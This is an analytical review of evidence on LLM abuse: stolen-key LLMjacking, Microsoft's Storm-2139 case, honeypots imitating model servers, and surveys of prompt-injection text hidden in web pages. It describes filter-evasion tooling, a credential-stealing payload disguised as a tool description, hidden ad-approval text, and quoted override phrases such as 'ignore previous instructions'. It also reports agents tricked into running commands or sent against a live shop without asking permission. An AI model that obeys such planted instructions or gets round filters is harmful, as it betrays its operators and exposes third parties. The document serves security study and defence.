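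Some of the intruders did not check whether the account was recording their prompts, so Sysdig could read what they wrote. About 95 per cent of the content was role play, in which the user chats with the model as if it were a fictional character, and most of these conversations were sexual. Many such users rely on SillyTavern, a free chat interface that works with many companies' models but requires users to arrange their own access to them. This access is expensive for someone who chats for hours, and Sysdig describes a market that supplies it through paid accounts, free trials and stolen keys, often behind a reverse proxy.

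The rest varied. One user sent a picture of a puzzle and asked for help getting a perfect score. Others had the model extract text from images, mostly adult ones. Another user asked a model to write a script that would query Claude 3 Opus continuously, start again whenever the model refused, and save the finished conversations to files. The script labelled these files as raw, uncurated output, so the user may have been collecting training text for another model, though Sysdig does not say so.

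Sysdig's language figures are harder to interpret. It puts English at 80 per cent and Korean at 10 per cent, but it also filtered the prompts down to about 4,800 and does not make clear whether the percentages describe the filtered set or the whole collection.

The sample also leans towards careless users, because it excludes anyone who checked for logging and left. According to Brucato, OAI Reverse Proxy refuses AWS keys on accounts with logging enabled. A professional with something to hide would be more likely to check than a hobbyist chatting with an invented character. The 95 per cent is good evidence of what careless users wanted, but Sysdig could not have measured how often more careful criminals used stolen model access for fraud or hacking.

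Sysdig interprets one case as evasion of sanctions. Someone submitted a Russian-language student project about a chatbot for timetables and grades, and names in the text let Sysdig identify a university in Russia. Sysdig treats the prompt as proof that the request came from inside the country, but the text is strong evidence only of the student's university, not of the student's location. American companies had restricted service to Russia, so the user likely wanted to evade the restriction, though avoiding payment is also a likely motive.

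The logs also record bolder behavior by intruders. Earlier intruders had avoided accounts that recorded prompts, but some now deleted the recording settings, and others switched on models that the owner had never enabled. CloudTrail records both actions, so other companies can search their own logs for them. Sysdig mentions one outside report, from the news site CybeNari, of stolen AWS credentials being tried on Bedrock models. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists Sysdig's report under an "alleged" incident. That caution is more warranted for the claims about cost and resale than for the log entries.

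### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft has given the clearest public account of a resale business. In late July 2024, it noticed people using customers' API keys for its Azure OpenAI Service to make images that its rules prohibit. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), thieves had taken the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and the group behind the business used them to generate thousands of harmful images.

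The complaint describes two programs. The first, de3u, let users request pictures from OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E, through a simple page without writing code. It tried to stop Microsoft's service from rewriting their requests into safer ones, and it reported when the content filter had refused a request, which helped users find wording that would pass. The second, a reverse proxy, passed requests from de3u to Azure with a stolen key attached and stored copies of the finished pictures on a rented server. The system could also remove the hidden data that marked a picture as AI-generated.

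The proxy was a version of the one Sysdig had named in May. Microsoft accuses the defendants of creating it, whereas Brucato describes it as an open-source project, which anyone could install. The overlap is evidence that people were running this software on stolen keys at more than one cloud provider, but it does not show that the intruders Sysdig reported belonged to the group Microsoft sued.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The legal news service Law360's case page, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), dates the suit to 19 December 2024. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025) explains that Microsoft filed under seal and that the court made the complaint public in January. Sealing a case stops defendants from learning of it in time to move their servers. The judge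 meanwhile authorised Microsoft to seize a website that the company called instrumental to the scheme.

On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Its blog post that day, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the pictures. Microsoft had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. The Hacker News (2025) used Sysdig's term LLMjacking for the whole campaign.

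After the seizure, members of the group's online channels speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers and, in some cases, wrote to those lawyers to blame one another. One email described a proxy with more than 3,500 users. A suspect who informs on a rival has reasons to exaggerate, and Microsoft, which reproduces such messages in its post, does not say that it confirmed the number.

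### What a court file adds to a company's word

The blog post and the complaint came out on the same day but differ on how the group got the keys. The complaint is probably more accurate, because a lawyer had to sign it. In the post, Microsoft says that the group used credentials "scraped from public sources", meaning that customers had left their keys where anyone could find them. In the complaint, Microsoft says that it does not know exactly how the defendants obtained all the keys, and that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in data from breaches.

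Different documents in an American civil case carry different weight:

| Document | Who stands behind it | Who has tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Company blog post | The company | Its own staff |
| Complaint | A lawyer, whom the court can punish for baseless claims | Nobody on the other side |
| Sworn declaration | A witness, who risks prosecution for lying | The judge, and the defendants if they appear |
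| Preliminary injunction | A judge who thinks the plaintiff likely to win | The judge, often without hearing a defence |
| Default judgment | A judge | The judge, who mostly accepts the complaint's facts because nobody has denied them |
| Judgment after a trial | A judge or jury | Both sides |

Of these documents, a declaration is the most useful for judging a technical claim. An investigator who signs one has to state what they examined and how they know what they say, and a plaintiff who wants a restraining order before the defendants hear of the case has to supply specific facts under oath, while a blog post doesn't have to do either. The injunction against Storm-2139 therefore means that a judge saw enough evidence to let Microsoft take over someone else's website, but not that the judge decided who had run it.

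Sometimes a court goes further and records findings. In another Microsoft case, against two unidentified defendants, a judge found in 2020 that the evidence in the record demonstrated violations of computer-crime and trademark law, according to the order in Justia's *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2*. The judge may not have written such findings, because winning parties often draft the order they want and the judge signs it, with or without changes. The default-judgment order that Microsoft sought against three people in New York still has "Proposed" in its title, *[Proposed] Order for Default Judgment and Permanent Injunction*.

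Microsoft makes the claims in its Storm-2139 complaint with varying certainty, somewhat as an intelligence report assigns confidence levels. It states as fact that the keys were stolen, but is only "informed and believes" that the remaining unnamed defendants were users of the service. It expects that further discovery, the stage at which a court can compel people to hand over evidence, "will yield evidence" of similar conduct before and after the period the complaint describes. One sentence says that the scheme continued until "at least January 2025 DATE", where "DATE" is evidently an unfilled placeholder.

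### What nobody has had to prove

A defendant in Iran or Vietnam has little reason to answer a lawsuit in Virginia, and a plaintiff can win without an answer. Microsoft won this way against two hackers it linked to North Korea. According to NK News' *Microsoft won a lawsuit against North Korean hackers* (2021), the court ruled for the company in November 2020 after the hackers had failed to respond for 90 days. The court awarded no damages. Nobody had questioned Microsoft's witnesses or offered another explanation of the logs.

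In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft's identification of the defendants needs the most scrutiny. Microsoft should know better than anyone how each stolen key was used on its service, since it normally stores prompts and generated images for up to 30 days. But it needs evidence from outside the service to connect a key to a nickname and the nickname to a person. For the defendant it calls "Fiz", Microsoft shows a LinkedIn profile with no followers and an anonymous post claiming that he had leaked his own first name. It may have much better evidence, such as records from hosting companies. A defence lawyer would ask for that evidence, and would also ask whether each defendant had sold access or had only written or run software that others misused.

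The amount of harm is also uncertain. Microsoft alleges losses above the $5,000 threshold in the federal computer-crime statute and says the group drained paying customers' balances, but the complaint includes no customer's bill. The more seriously harmed victims are the women and men in the sexual images. Microsoft rightly left the pictures, prompts and celebrities' names out of its filings to protect them, so outsiders have to rely on its description. If that description is accurate, the case shows harm to a victim, the highest step of evidence in this reference, which Sysdig's reports do not clearly reach.

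Criminal charges would require a higher standard of proof. In February 2025, Microsoft said it was preparing referrals to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's operations with entries up to June 2026, credits the court-ordered seizure with cutting off the group's revenue but mentions no judgment, arrest or conviction. The omission is informative because the list does report arrests in Nigeria over one phishing service and prison sentences in Egypt over another.

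In *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI "Hacking as a Service" Scheme*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the lawsuit a positive move but was not sure it would matter in the end. A seized website is fairly easy to replace, and the proxy software was available to anyone. According to Microsoft's complaint, the company ended the use of the stolen Azure keys by cancelling and replacing them about three months before it sued.

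## Decoy model servers and the traffic they record

People can use a language model at somebody else's expense by stealing a key or by finding a model server that doesn't require one. Many people run models on their own machines with Ollama, a free program that takes requests over a network. By default, it requires no password and only programs on the same machine can reach it, but an owner who changes one setting to let colleagues connect may open it to the whole internet. Elzer and colleagues cite a count of 152,137 such servers over 362 days.

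Researchers set up honeypots that look like model servers and record every visit. Most visits are automated requests to identify the server and list its models. News sites have reported the totals, which run to tens or hundreds of thousands, as attacks on AI.

### Imitating a model without running one

*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a decoy of the same name that imitates 14 services, including Ollama, the interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic, and LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to several companies' models. When a visitor asks which models the server has, InferD replies with one of 15 to 20 prepared lists. When a visitor sends a prompt, it replies with one of 40 to 60 prepared answers and varies small details, such as the token count. If a visitor tells it to download a model or run a command, InferD records the instruction, sends a plausible reply and does nothing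 else.

A real model would make the decoy more convincing, but it would cost money to run, its varying answers would make the records harder to analyse, and strangers could misuse it. InferD never needs to contact anyone, so its designers could have the operating system block every outside connection it tries to start. Even a programming error could not then turn the decoy into a relay for attacks on others.

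The designers also had to preserve visitors' addresses. A common way of packaging server software replaces each visitor's address with that of an internal gateway and gives no error message. The log looks complete, but every visit seems to come from the same place.

Elzer and colleagues' decoy, Ollure, imitates only Ollama. Its simpler version sends fixed replies. The other version records a visitor's actions, so a model that the visitor "downloads" then appears in the list of models. It can also do basic sums and repeat words on request. The team timed a real Ollama server and added matching delays to both versions. A short answer takes two to three seconds, loading a different model takes nearly a minute, and downloading a model with eight billion parameters takes 512 seconds.

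### How a visitor could tell

The easiest way to recognize InferD as a decoy is to ask it a question with a checkable answer, because its prepared reply will usually be wrong. InferD also answers in milliseconds, while a real model needs seconds, and it starts to repeat replies after a few dozen requests. Its security certificate may differ from the real provider's. A visitor can also tell the server to contact an address that the visitor controls. InferD will not make the connection, but a strict firewall would also prevent a real server from making it.

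Ollure received more arithmetic questions than any other kind of prompt, about 31,700 in all, such as "What is 7 multiplied by 8?" Elzer and colleagues think that visitors were checking whether the server worked or which model it ran. Such questions would also expose a decoy that gives fixed replies. But the simpler version of Ollure received more than twice as many requests as the version that could add, from almost the same number of addresses, so most visitors' scripts evidently kept sending requests after a wrong answer. More careful visitors may well have stopped, so decoys tend to undercount the most skilled attackers.

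Decoys can also distort counts of exposed servers. Censys, which scans the internet and publishes a searchable index of the results, noticed Ollama machines on an Amazon network that offered an implausible number of unrelated services. *Ollama Drama*, from Censys, shows one that was already labeled as a honeypot in the index, which attackers can also search.

### GreyNoise's 91,403 sessions

In January 2026 GreyNoise, a company that runs honeypots across the internet, reported that its imitation Ollama servers had recorded 91,403 "attack sessions" since October. It described two campaigns and reached a different judgement about who was behind each.

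One campaign tested Ollama's function for downloading models. The caller is supposed to supply a model's name, but Ollama will also accept a web address and contact it. This type of flaw, called server-side request forgery, may let an outsider use the server to reach other machines inside the owner's network. The callers in this campaign supplied addresses from a public testing service that reports when a server contacts them.

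GreyNoise judged that these visitors were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, because such callback tests are standard in their work. The requests came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99 per cent of them shared one technical signature. GreyNoise inferred that the visitors had used the same tool, most likely the free vulnerability scanner Nuclei, on rented servers. It added that the scale and a burst of 1,688 sessions in 48 hours around Christmas suggested people going beyond ordinary research. A callback test takes nothing from the server, which fits a researcher, but the evidence cannot rule out criminals, who can use the same free tools to learn the same thing.

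The other campaign began on 28 December and accounted for most of the total. In eleven days two IP addresses generated 80,469 sessions and tried at least 73 model endpoints, covering OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and most other large developers. GreyNoise concluded that the visitor was looking for misconfigured proxies that would give outsiders access to paid models. The messages were harmless. The most frequent was "hi", and others asked how many states the United States has or how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". Such questions can show which model is answering without triggering security alerts.

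GreyNoise called this visitor a professional threat actor who was building a list of targets. Its best evidence is that its sensors had already recorded attempts from the same two addresses to exploit more than 200 known flaws. Hosting companies own both addresses and can rent them to different customers over time, so somebody else might have made those attempts. But one of the flaws, React2Shell, became public only in December 2025, so at least some of the earlier activity was recent.

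GreyNoise's argument from volume is weaker. The company writes that eighty thousand requests "represent investment", but 80,469 sessions in eleven days is only about five a minute, which two cheap rented servers could easily handle. The visitor probably questioned many other servers, but the decoys could not record that. It is also unclear what GreyNoise is counting. It lists five prompts with a combined 88,570 uses, which is more than the campaign's total sessions, and its summary does not explain the difference.

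The two addresses produced 88 per cent of GreyNoise's total. GreyNoise had itself described every session as an attack, and several outlets went further:

- Hackread's *Hackers Launch Over 91,000 Attacks on AI Systems Using Fake Ollama Servers* reads as if the hackers had set up the fake servers.
- ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026) brings in OpenAI, though the visitors had only sent requests in a format that OpenAI's service also uses.
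- eSecurity Planet's *AI Deployments Targeted in 91,000+ Attack Sessions* turns the decoys into deployments.

"Probing," in the title of Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026), is more accurate than "assaults," the word Arghire used in *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm*. Arghire did report that researchers were probably behind one of the campaigns.

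### One address, 63,690 requests

Elzer and colleagues published enough detail to show how much a single visitor can affect a total. They ran four copies of Ollure for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026, two in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and two at the Technical University of Denmark, where they work. The decoys recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. Of these, 79.36 per cent were only for information about the server or its models. Another 19 per cent were for a model to process text, and just over 1 per cent were attempts to download, create, upload or delete a model.

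The typical address sent two or three requests to a decoy. One address sent 63,690 to a single decoy, about 22 per cent of all the traffic in the study. A script that contacted the server every two minutes for twelve weeks would produce roughly that many requests. The decoy must have been the simpler one in Frankfurt, because the simpler one at the university received only 47,134 requests in total. The address therefore accounted for about 41 per cent of the Frankfurt decoy's traffic.

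If the owner of that script had switched it off before the study began, the total would have fallen to 227,197, while the number of addresses would have fallen by one at most. A headline based on requests would have reported a fifth fewer attacks, although practically the same number of people had shown an interest. The same problem affects comparisons between studies, including one of HIVE-AI, a decoy by Yáñez and Tobón that imitates five AI services:

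| Decoys | Period | Recorded traffic | Addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIVE-AI | 20 days | 16,682 requests | 1,229 |
| InferD | Eight weeks | 24,192 requests | 2,342 |
| Ollure | 84 days | 290,887 requests | 2,793 |

Ollure recorded twelve times as many requests as InferD, but from only 19 per cent more addresses. As in Sysdig's data, the number of addresses is a better measure of how widespread interest is than the number of requests, but it also depends on where the decoys are. About 65 per cent of Ollure's visitors contacted only one of its four copies, so a researcher with a single decoy would have missed many of them.

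The exploitation attempts in the Danish data are few but more informative. In 55 download requests, visitors replaced the model's name with the path to a file, such as one holding cloud passwords. Others hid commands for installing cryptocurrency-mining software in the definition of a new model. In 27 requests, visitors tried to plant text asking the server's users for a Bitcoin "donation". In 172 prompts, visitors told the model to pretend to be a more capable one. A reseller passing off a free model as an expensive one would have reason to do this, though Elzer and colleagues do not suggest that explanation.

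Even an exploitation attempt may be a test. One visitor, using a Russian internet provider, tried a series of flaws and put CVE numbers, some of them nonexistent, in the model names. Other names contained the words "probe" and "canary". The visitor also injected an instruction for the model to send users' data to a domain reserved for examples in documentation, where no thief could collect it. Elzer and colleagues describe an exploitation campaign, but the details fit someone testing a scanning script at least as well. The visitor had no permission in either case, so these were attempts in the wild.

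### Telling a researcher from an attacker

GreyNoise and Zenity Labs reached different conclusions about the same kind of callback test. In *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon*, Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security for AI agents, reports a few dozen such requests from three addresses between 24 March and 11 April 2026. This supports GreyNoise's finding that people were testing Ollama servers this way. But Zenity Labs judged the activity to be more than ordinary bug hunting, because several services had flagged the addresses as malicious and one was an exit from Tor, a network that hides its users' locations.

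Both clues are weak. Security services may flag an address simply because it scans other machines, which researchers also do, and a Tor exit carries the traffic of many unrelated people. The callback addresses in Zenity Labs' records contained the word "rogue", as did most of those that Ollure recorded that summer. This suggests that the visitors used a common tool, but it does little to show whether they were the same people.

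In a separate report on its decoys, Zenity Labs counts about 60,000 requests from 235 addresses between February and June 2026 that did little more than check whether a server was working. Two of the addresses together sent about 44,000 greetings. Zenity Labs suspected a malicious campaign, partly because of the volume and because nobody had verified that the visitors meant well. However, those two addresses accounted for most of the volume, and nobody had established the visitors' intent either way.

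One of those machines tried 40 different API keys on an imitation LiteLLM server, including a well-known default key. This is better evidence that somebody was looking for free access, because a survey of exposed servers would not need to guess keys.

Companies such as Censys and Shodan, which index the internet, scan from known addresses, so analysts can filter out some harmless traffic. Hammouchi and Lenzini found that recognised scanning services made up a substantial share of InferD's visitors. For the remaining traffic, the content of a request usually indicates intent better than the reputation of the address it came from.

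### A program for stealing keys

InferD's most important finding came from 601 requests, about 2.5 per cent of its traffic, that three addresses sent to the imitation LiteLLM server. The real LiteLLM has a function that tests the connection to an outside tool and lets the caller specify which program to start. These visitors supplied their own program. InferD saved the code without running it, and Hammouchi and Lenzini decoded it.

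On a real server, the program would have searched running processes and configuration files for credentials, including keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud. It would then have used the server's cloud identity to open password stores. The program was designed to send everything it found back to LiteLLM in its reply, disguised as a tool description, so a defender who watched only for connections to unfamiliar addresses would have missed the theft.

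The decoy captured two versions of the tool, the first from a mobile network in Tunisia and the second, three days later, from a data centre in Germany. The second version had added code for Microsoft's cloud and for Kubernetes, a system for managing many servers. The two versions were about 93 per cent alike, and requests from all three addresses gave the same unusual name for the software. Hammouchi and Lenzini conclude that somebody was actively developing the tool. Separate users could have obtained the same code, so the researchers do not conclude that one person sent all the requests.

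The 601 requests are much stronger evidence of hostile intent than thousands of greetings, because a researcher would not need a program that collects a stranger's passwords. Counting requests gives each of them the same weight as a "hi". Even so, they show only that someone made an attempt.

### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Pillar Security, another company that sells protection for AI systems, claims to have traced such traffic to a business that profits from it. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) report 35,000 attack sessions on the company's decoys in December 2025 and January 2026. They describe a supply chain in which bots find exposed servers, other machines test them, and a marketplace called silver.inc sells access to more than 30 providers' models at discounts of 40 to 60 per cent. They attribute the operation to someone using the alias "Hecker".

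None of the evidence in this account identifies a person. The alias is the best supported part, because the marketplace's administration page displayed a greeting from "Hecker". Cohen and Fogel also use shared email settings and Cloudflare nameservers to connect the marketplace to a second service, which others had accused of attacking its competitors. The nameservers are a weak clue on their own, since Cloudflare assigns the same ones to many unrelated customers.

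The link between the marketplace and the hijacked servers matters more, but Pillar's public overview gives less evidence for it. Machines "tied to" the marketplace tested servers an average of two to eight hours after public scans. Cohen and Fogel acknowledge that the operators may have been reading public scan results, in which case the scanning bots could have belonged to someone else. The overview also describes no purchase traced to a hijacked server. The marketplace could instead have obtained its access from stolen keys or free trials, like the sellers Sysdig described in 2024.

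The 35,000 sessions do not measure the size of the operation either, because by late January 60 per cent of the traffic came from what Pillar considers a separate group, which was looking for servers that connect models to tools and databases. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* attributes all the sessions to the campaign. Pillar's title calls it the first attributed LLMjacking campaign with a commercial marketplace, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft having named four people in its lawsuit eleven months earlier.

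GreyNoise may have recorded part of the same operation. Pillar advises defenders to block a range of 256 addresses that it associates with the marketplace. One of GreyNoise's two busiest addresses, which produced 30,514 sessions, is in that range. The dates also overlap. These overlaps make it more likely that GreyNoise's visitor was looking for access to sell, although a hosting company can rent one range to many customers. Adding the two firms' totals could therefore count the same visitor twice.

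Nobody seems to have publicly disputed Pillar's attribution, but there is little sign that anyone has independently checked it. Wiz's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (2026), an entry in a public database of cloud incidents, names Hecker as the actor and cites only Pillar's post.

### From an attempt to a victim

Decoys are good at showing what strangers look for, which tools they use and what they try to do, but not how often the same attempts succeed against real companies.

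A decoy that runs real software can show whether an attack works on the decoy itself. The cloud security company Wiz used such decoys for 90 days, and attackers installed cryptocurrency-mining programs on some of them. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* also describes attackers returning results from the decoys through a fake tool description, a method that InferD had recorded but not run.

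Wiz attributes some of the commands that ran on its decoys to prompt injection. Its evidence is a record of the programs that started, not the text that the attackers sent, and Wiz says that the prompt it prints is its own reconstruction. The record is direct evidence that the commands ran, but Wiz is inferring that somebody tricked an AI agent into running them.

Planted credentials, known as honeytokens, could also show whether thieves try to use the keys they steal, because the owner learns when somebody tries a fake one. Nobody used any of InferD's honeytokens in eight weeks. Hammouchi and Lenzini do not conclude that such abuse is rare, because they had not yet placed the keys where thieves look for them.

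In a few cases the intended victim was someone other than the decoy's owner. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that visitors used the company's decoys as free models for their own AI agents. One visitor connected Strix, an agent that looks for security flaws, directed it at the live website of a French online shop, and told it to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes another case, in which an operator supplied hacking tools but no target. Zenity Labs interprets this as setup and testing.

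Elzer and colleagues saw nobody use Ollure to attack others, perhaps because an agent can do little with prepared replies. Zenity's records are evidence that somebody tried to use a stranger's server against the French shop. Only the shop's own records could show whether the agent got in or did any damage.

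## Instructions to AI agents hidden in public web pages

Attackers who use indirect prompt injection on the web put instructions on a page in the hope that an AI agent will read them. Researchers' decoys depend on attackers making contact, so finding these instructions requires searching web pages. Four groups published the results of such searches in March and April 2026, and their counts ranged from ten to more than 15,000.

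Two of the groups work for security companies and reported what their employers' products had detected. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March, and Sewani published *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* for Forcepoint in April. The other two groups searched Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. Google (2026) published its findings in a blog post on 23 April, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, by Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), is the only academic study of the four.

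| Study | Where it looked | How it filtered | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | Telemetry from Palo Alto Networks | Little detail given | A scam advertisement, 12 other cases and 22 techniques, with percentages but no totals |
| Google | Common Crawl, in monthly copies of two to three billion pages | Set phrases, then Google's model Gemini, then people | A 32 per cent rise in malicious cases, with no totals |
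| Sewani | Live sites in Forcepoint's telemetry | Four set phrases, then analysis | Ten payloads |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion Common Crawl pages, plus the internet indexes Censys and Shodan | 3,963 set phrases, then rules and human review | 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages |

Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because a search for set phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" misses anything worded differently. They list other gaps, including instructions in other languages or inside images. A site can also show an instruction only to AI agents and send the archive's crawler a page without it.

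### An advertisement written for its own inspector

Unit 42's most detailed case is a scam page it first reported in December 2025. The page offered "military glasses" at a fake discount, with invented customer comments underneath. Visitors who clicked the discount saw a "Buy Now" button that led to a checkout on another site. The page's code also contained hidden text aimed at AI systems that screen advertisements. The text claimed that a compliance team had already validated the ad and repeated the word "APPROVED" many times.

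Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts on the page. Some of the text had a font size of zero, matched the background colour or sat far off screen. Some was in French, Chinese, Russian or Hebrew, or replaced Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, so that a filter looking for English phrases would miss it. One script waited to decode its message until a quick scan would have finished. Another attempt used text meant to close the checker's data record and add a line saying that the advertisement had passed.

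Only one of these would have to work on the checker. But whoever wrote the page left labels in the code, such as "Layer 1: font-size 0 basic injection", which suggests they were working through a list of known tricks without knowing which would succeed.

The evidence of intent is good, because the page had a working checkout and the hidden text served the business behind it. Unit 42 has no evidence that the text had any effect. It names no advertising platform that checked the page, and it says it is "not aware of any confirmed real-world instances" in which such an attack succeeded against a deployed ad checker. Yet in the heading for the same passage, it calls the case the first real-world "AI Ad Review Bypass".

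Proving that hidden text got a scam past an advertising platform's checker would require the platform's logs. The platform would also have to run the same page without the hidden text and see whether the checker rejected it, because a checker can approve a scam that contains no hidden text.

### "Critical" jokes

Unit 42 grades each case by what the page's owner apparently wanted, because defenders can rarely see which attacks succeed. Playful or protective text is "low", biased hiring or reviews are "medium", and fraud is "high". "Critical" covers destructive commands and leaks of sensitive information. Three of the 12 numbered cases received that grade:

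- A hidden comment contains an order to "delete your database".
- A page meant to deter scrapers, which are programs that copy web content in bulk, includes a command to erase a Linux machine's files. It adds a "fork bomb", a line of code that crashes a computer by starting endless copies of itself.
- A copyright notice in the visible footer of a personal website asks an AI system working for a company to reveal the company's contact data.

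Unit 42 rated the scam advertisement, which had a shop attached, only "high", below the three pages it rated "critical". A vandal could have written the instructions on any of those three pages, but so could a site owner annoyed by scrapers, as a joke or a protest. Unit 42 does not report asking the owners. Google found similar commands to delete a user's files and judged the example it printed "unlikely to succeed". It attributed most of what it found in this category to people who seemed to be running experiments or pranks.

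Grading by intent helps a company decide which attacks to test its own agents against, but it doesn't measure how much damage a page is likely to cause, which depends largely on what the agent can do. An order to delete a database has no effect on a program that can only write summaries. An order to print a word five million times, graded "low", could cost an agent's owner money if the agent started to obey. All of Unit 42's cases, whatever their grade, count as attempts on this reference's scale of evidence.

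Sewani's ten payloads raise the same doubts about intent. One is an instruction to AI assistants to send "the secret API key" and not to "spit out the flag", and "flag" is the usual word for the planted secret in a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge. Another is in a comment labelled "AI funnies", a label Sewani interprets as cover in case somebody inspects the code. A third is a request for a poem about corn. A fourth is an instruction to any AI summarising a blog to credit its writer, mention his consulting work and repeat the word "cows". Sewani acknowledges that the fourth may be a test of whether injection works, but he presents all ten as the work of attackers.

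The payload that looks most like theft is an instruction to send $5,000 through a PayPal link. Sewani argues that the exact amount and steps show it was ready for use in an attack. They are also consistent with a prank, since a thief who hoped to go unnoticed might ask for less. The same site appears in Unit 42's list from the month before, so adding the two companies' findings together counts it twice.

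Unit 42 puts irrelevant output at 28.6 per cent of intents, data destruction at 14.2 per cent and evasion of content moderation at 9.5 per cent. These percentages are hard to use because Unit 42 gives no absolute numbers and doesn't explain whether it counted pages or separate instructions. If it counted instructions and the total was about 250, the 24 on the scam advertisement alone would make up 9.5 per cent. Outsiders can check only the 16 addresses that Unit 42 lists as containing injected prompts.

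### Eight pages in a million

Google found that most matches in a simple search were harmless. Many were in research papers, educational posts and security articles that discuss prompt injection. Unit 42's article, for example, begins with a visible directive telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands below. A phrase filter could easily flag the article, and a reviewer would then have to decide what to do with an instruction to AI agents that is meant to prevent harm.

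Even a very accurate detector would struggle, because the pages it is looking for are so rare. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed instructions on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion Common Crawl pages, or about eight in a million. (The other 2,046 pages in their total came from targeted searches of Censys and Shodan, so they don't belong in this calculation.) Suppose that a detector finds every one of the 9,676 and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the rest:

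- Correct flags: 9,676
- False flags: 1,200,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,200,000
- Share of flags that are correct: 9,676 ÷ 1,209,676 = 0.8 per cent

Using all 11,722 pages would raise the share of correct flags only to just under 1 per cent. A firm could truthfully advertise a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand for a detector when more than 99 per cent of its flags are wrong. For half its flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about eight pages in a million.

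Khodayari and colleagues' phrase list came close to that standard. It matched 20,350 Common Crawl pages, of which 10,674 were false alarms, or nine per million pages searched. A search this narrow returns few enough pages for people to review, but it misses other wordings. Google put Gemini between the phrase search and the human reviewers. This saves labour, but Khodayari and colleagues point out that a language model used as a detector may itself be vulnerable to the instructions it reads.

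Khodayari and colleagues exempted matches in HTTP headers from their review and accepted them all as genuine. Headers are technical notes that a server sends with a page, and browsers don't display them. Header matches make up 7,887 of the 15,387 instructions, just over half. The assumption is sensible, since nobody would put a tutorial on prompt injection in a header. A match there is good evidence that somebody wrote the text on purpose, but weaker evidence that a model would ever receive it. Khodayari and colleagues argue that headers are a good place for instructions because software processes them early, but an agent's software may discard the headers and pass only the page's text to the model.

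### Site owners and uninvited readers

About 81 per cent of the instructions in Common Crawl came from the site's own operator. Another 18 per cent were in material that a site publishes for others, such as job advertisements, and fewer than 2 per cent were in comments and other user posts. Few of the instructions fit the usual picture of this attack, in which a criminal plants text on somebody else's website, as in the earlier hotel review example.

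Most of the instructions also have little to do with theft. The most common, with 3,504 copies, tells the reader to ignore previous instructions and return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by purpose, often giving one instruction several labels:

| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system or spoiling its output | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
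| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Replacing the task, with no clear aim | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Extracting secrets | 13 |

They call disruption offensive and the protection of material defensive, but the difference can depend on a single sentence. One of their defensive examples orders the AI to return random numbers, then declares that any company training a model on the site gives up its intellectual property. Without that declaration, the same order would look offensive, even though the site's owner may simply want to keep scrapers away in both cases. These instructions still count as attempts in the wild, because the AI system's operator has not agreed to them. But the operator may have sent a scraper to the site without permission, so it isn't obvious which of them is the attacker.

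Employers and job applicants both use the technique. Some employers hide instructions in the application process telling AI systems to begin their response with "I AM A BOT", which exposes applicants who let software write for them. Some applicants hide instructions telling an employer's screening software to rate them as the best candidate ever and mark everyone else down.

The evidence that these studies lack could come from a kind of trap that uses hidden text containing instructions for an AI agent to contact a particular server, name its model and add two numbers. An ordinary crawler would not work out the sum, so a request containing the right answer would be strong evidence that a model had read the text and acted on it. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 instructions of this general type, which they call honeypots, on 18 hosts (roughly, websites or servers). The people who run the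 receiving servers may know far more about success rates than anyone who scans web pages.

### Counting pages, sites and authors

The total number of pages overstates how many people are writing these instructions. Khodayari and colleagues grouped similar wordings into 363 templates, 54 of which cover 95 per cent of the instructions. Five of the ten most common templates appear on some 3,400 pages but no more than six hosts. One of the five, which sends the user to a named website and ends with "Stop here", has 1,262 copies, all on one host. Sewani describes hidden text that closely matches it and calls the technique one of the most widely deployed in the wild. He may be describing the same site, but Khodayari and colleagues do not name the sites they studied.

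Host counts can also be misleading. An instruction to repeat a fixed phrase indefinitely appears about once on each of 1,018 hosts. A header named "X-LLM" appears almost exactly as many times, on 1,017 hosts. Most likely, the instruction is in the header, and one operator or one piece of software put it on all those machines.

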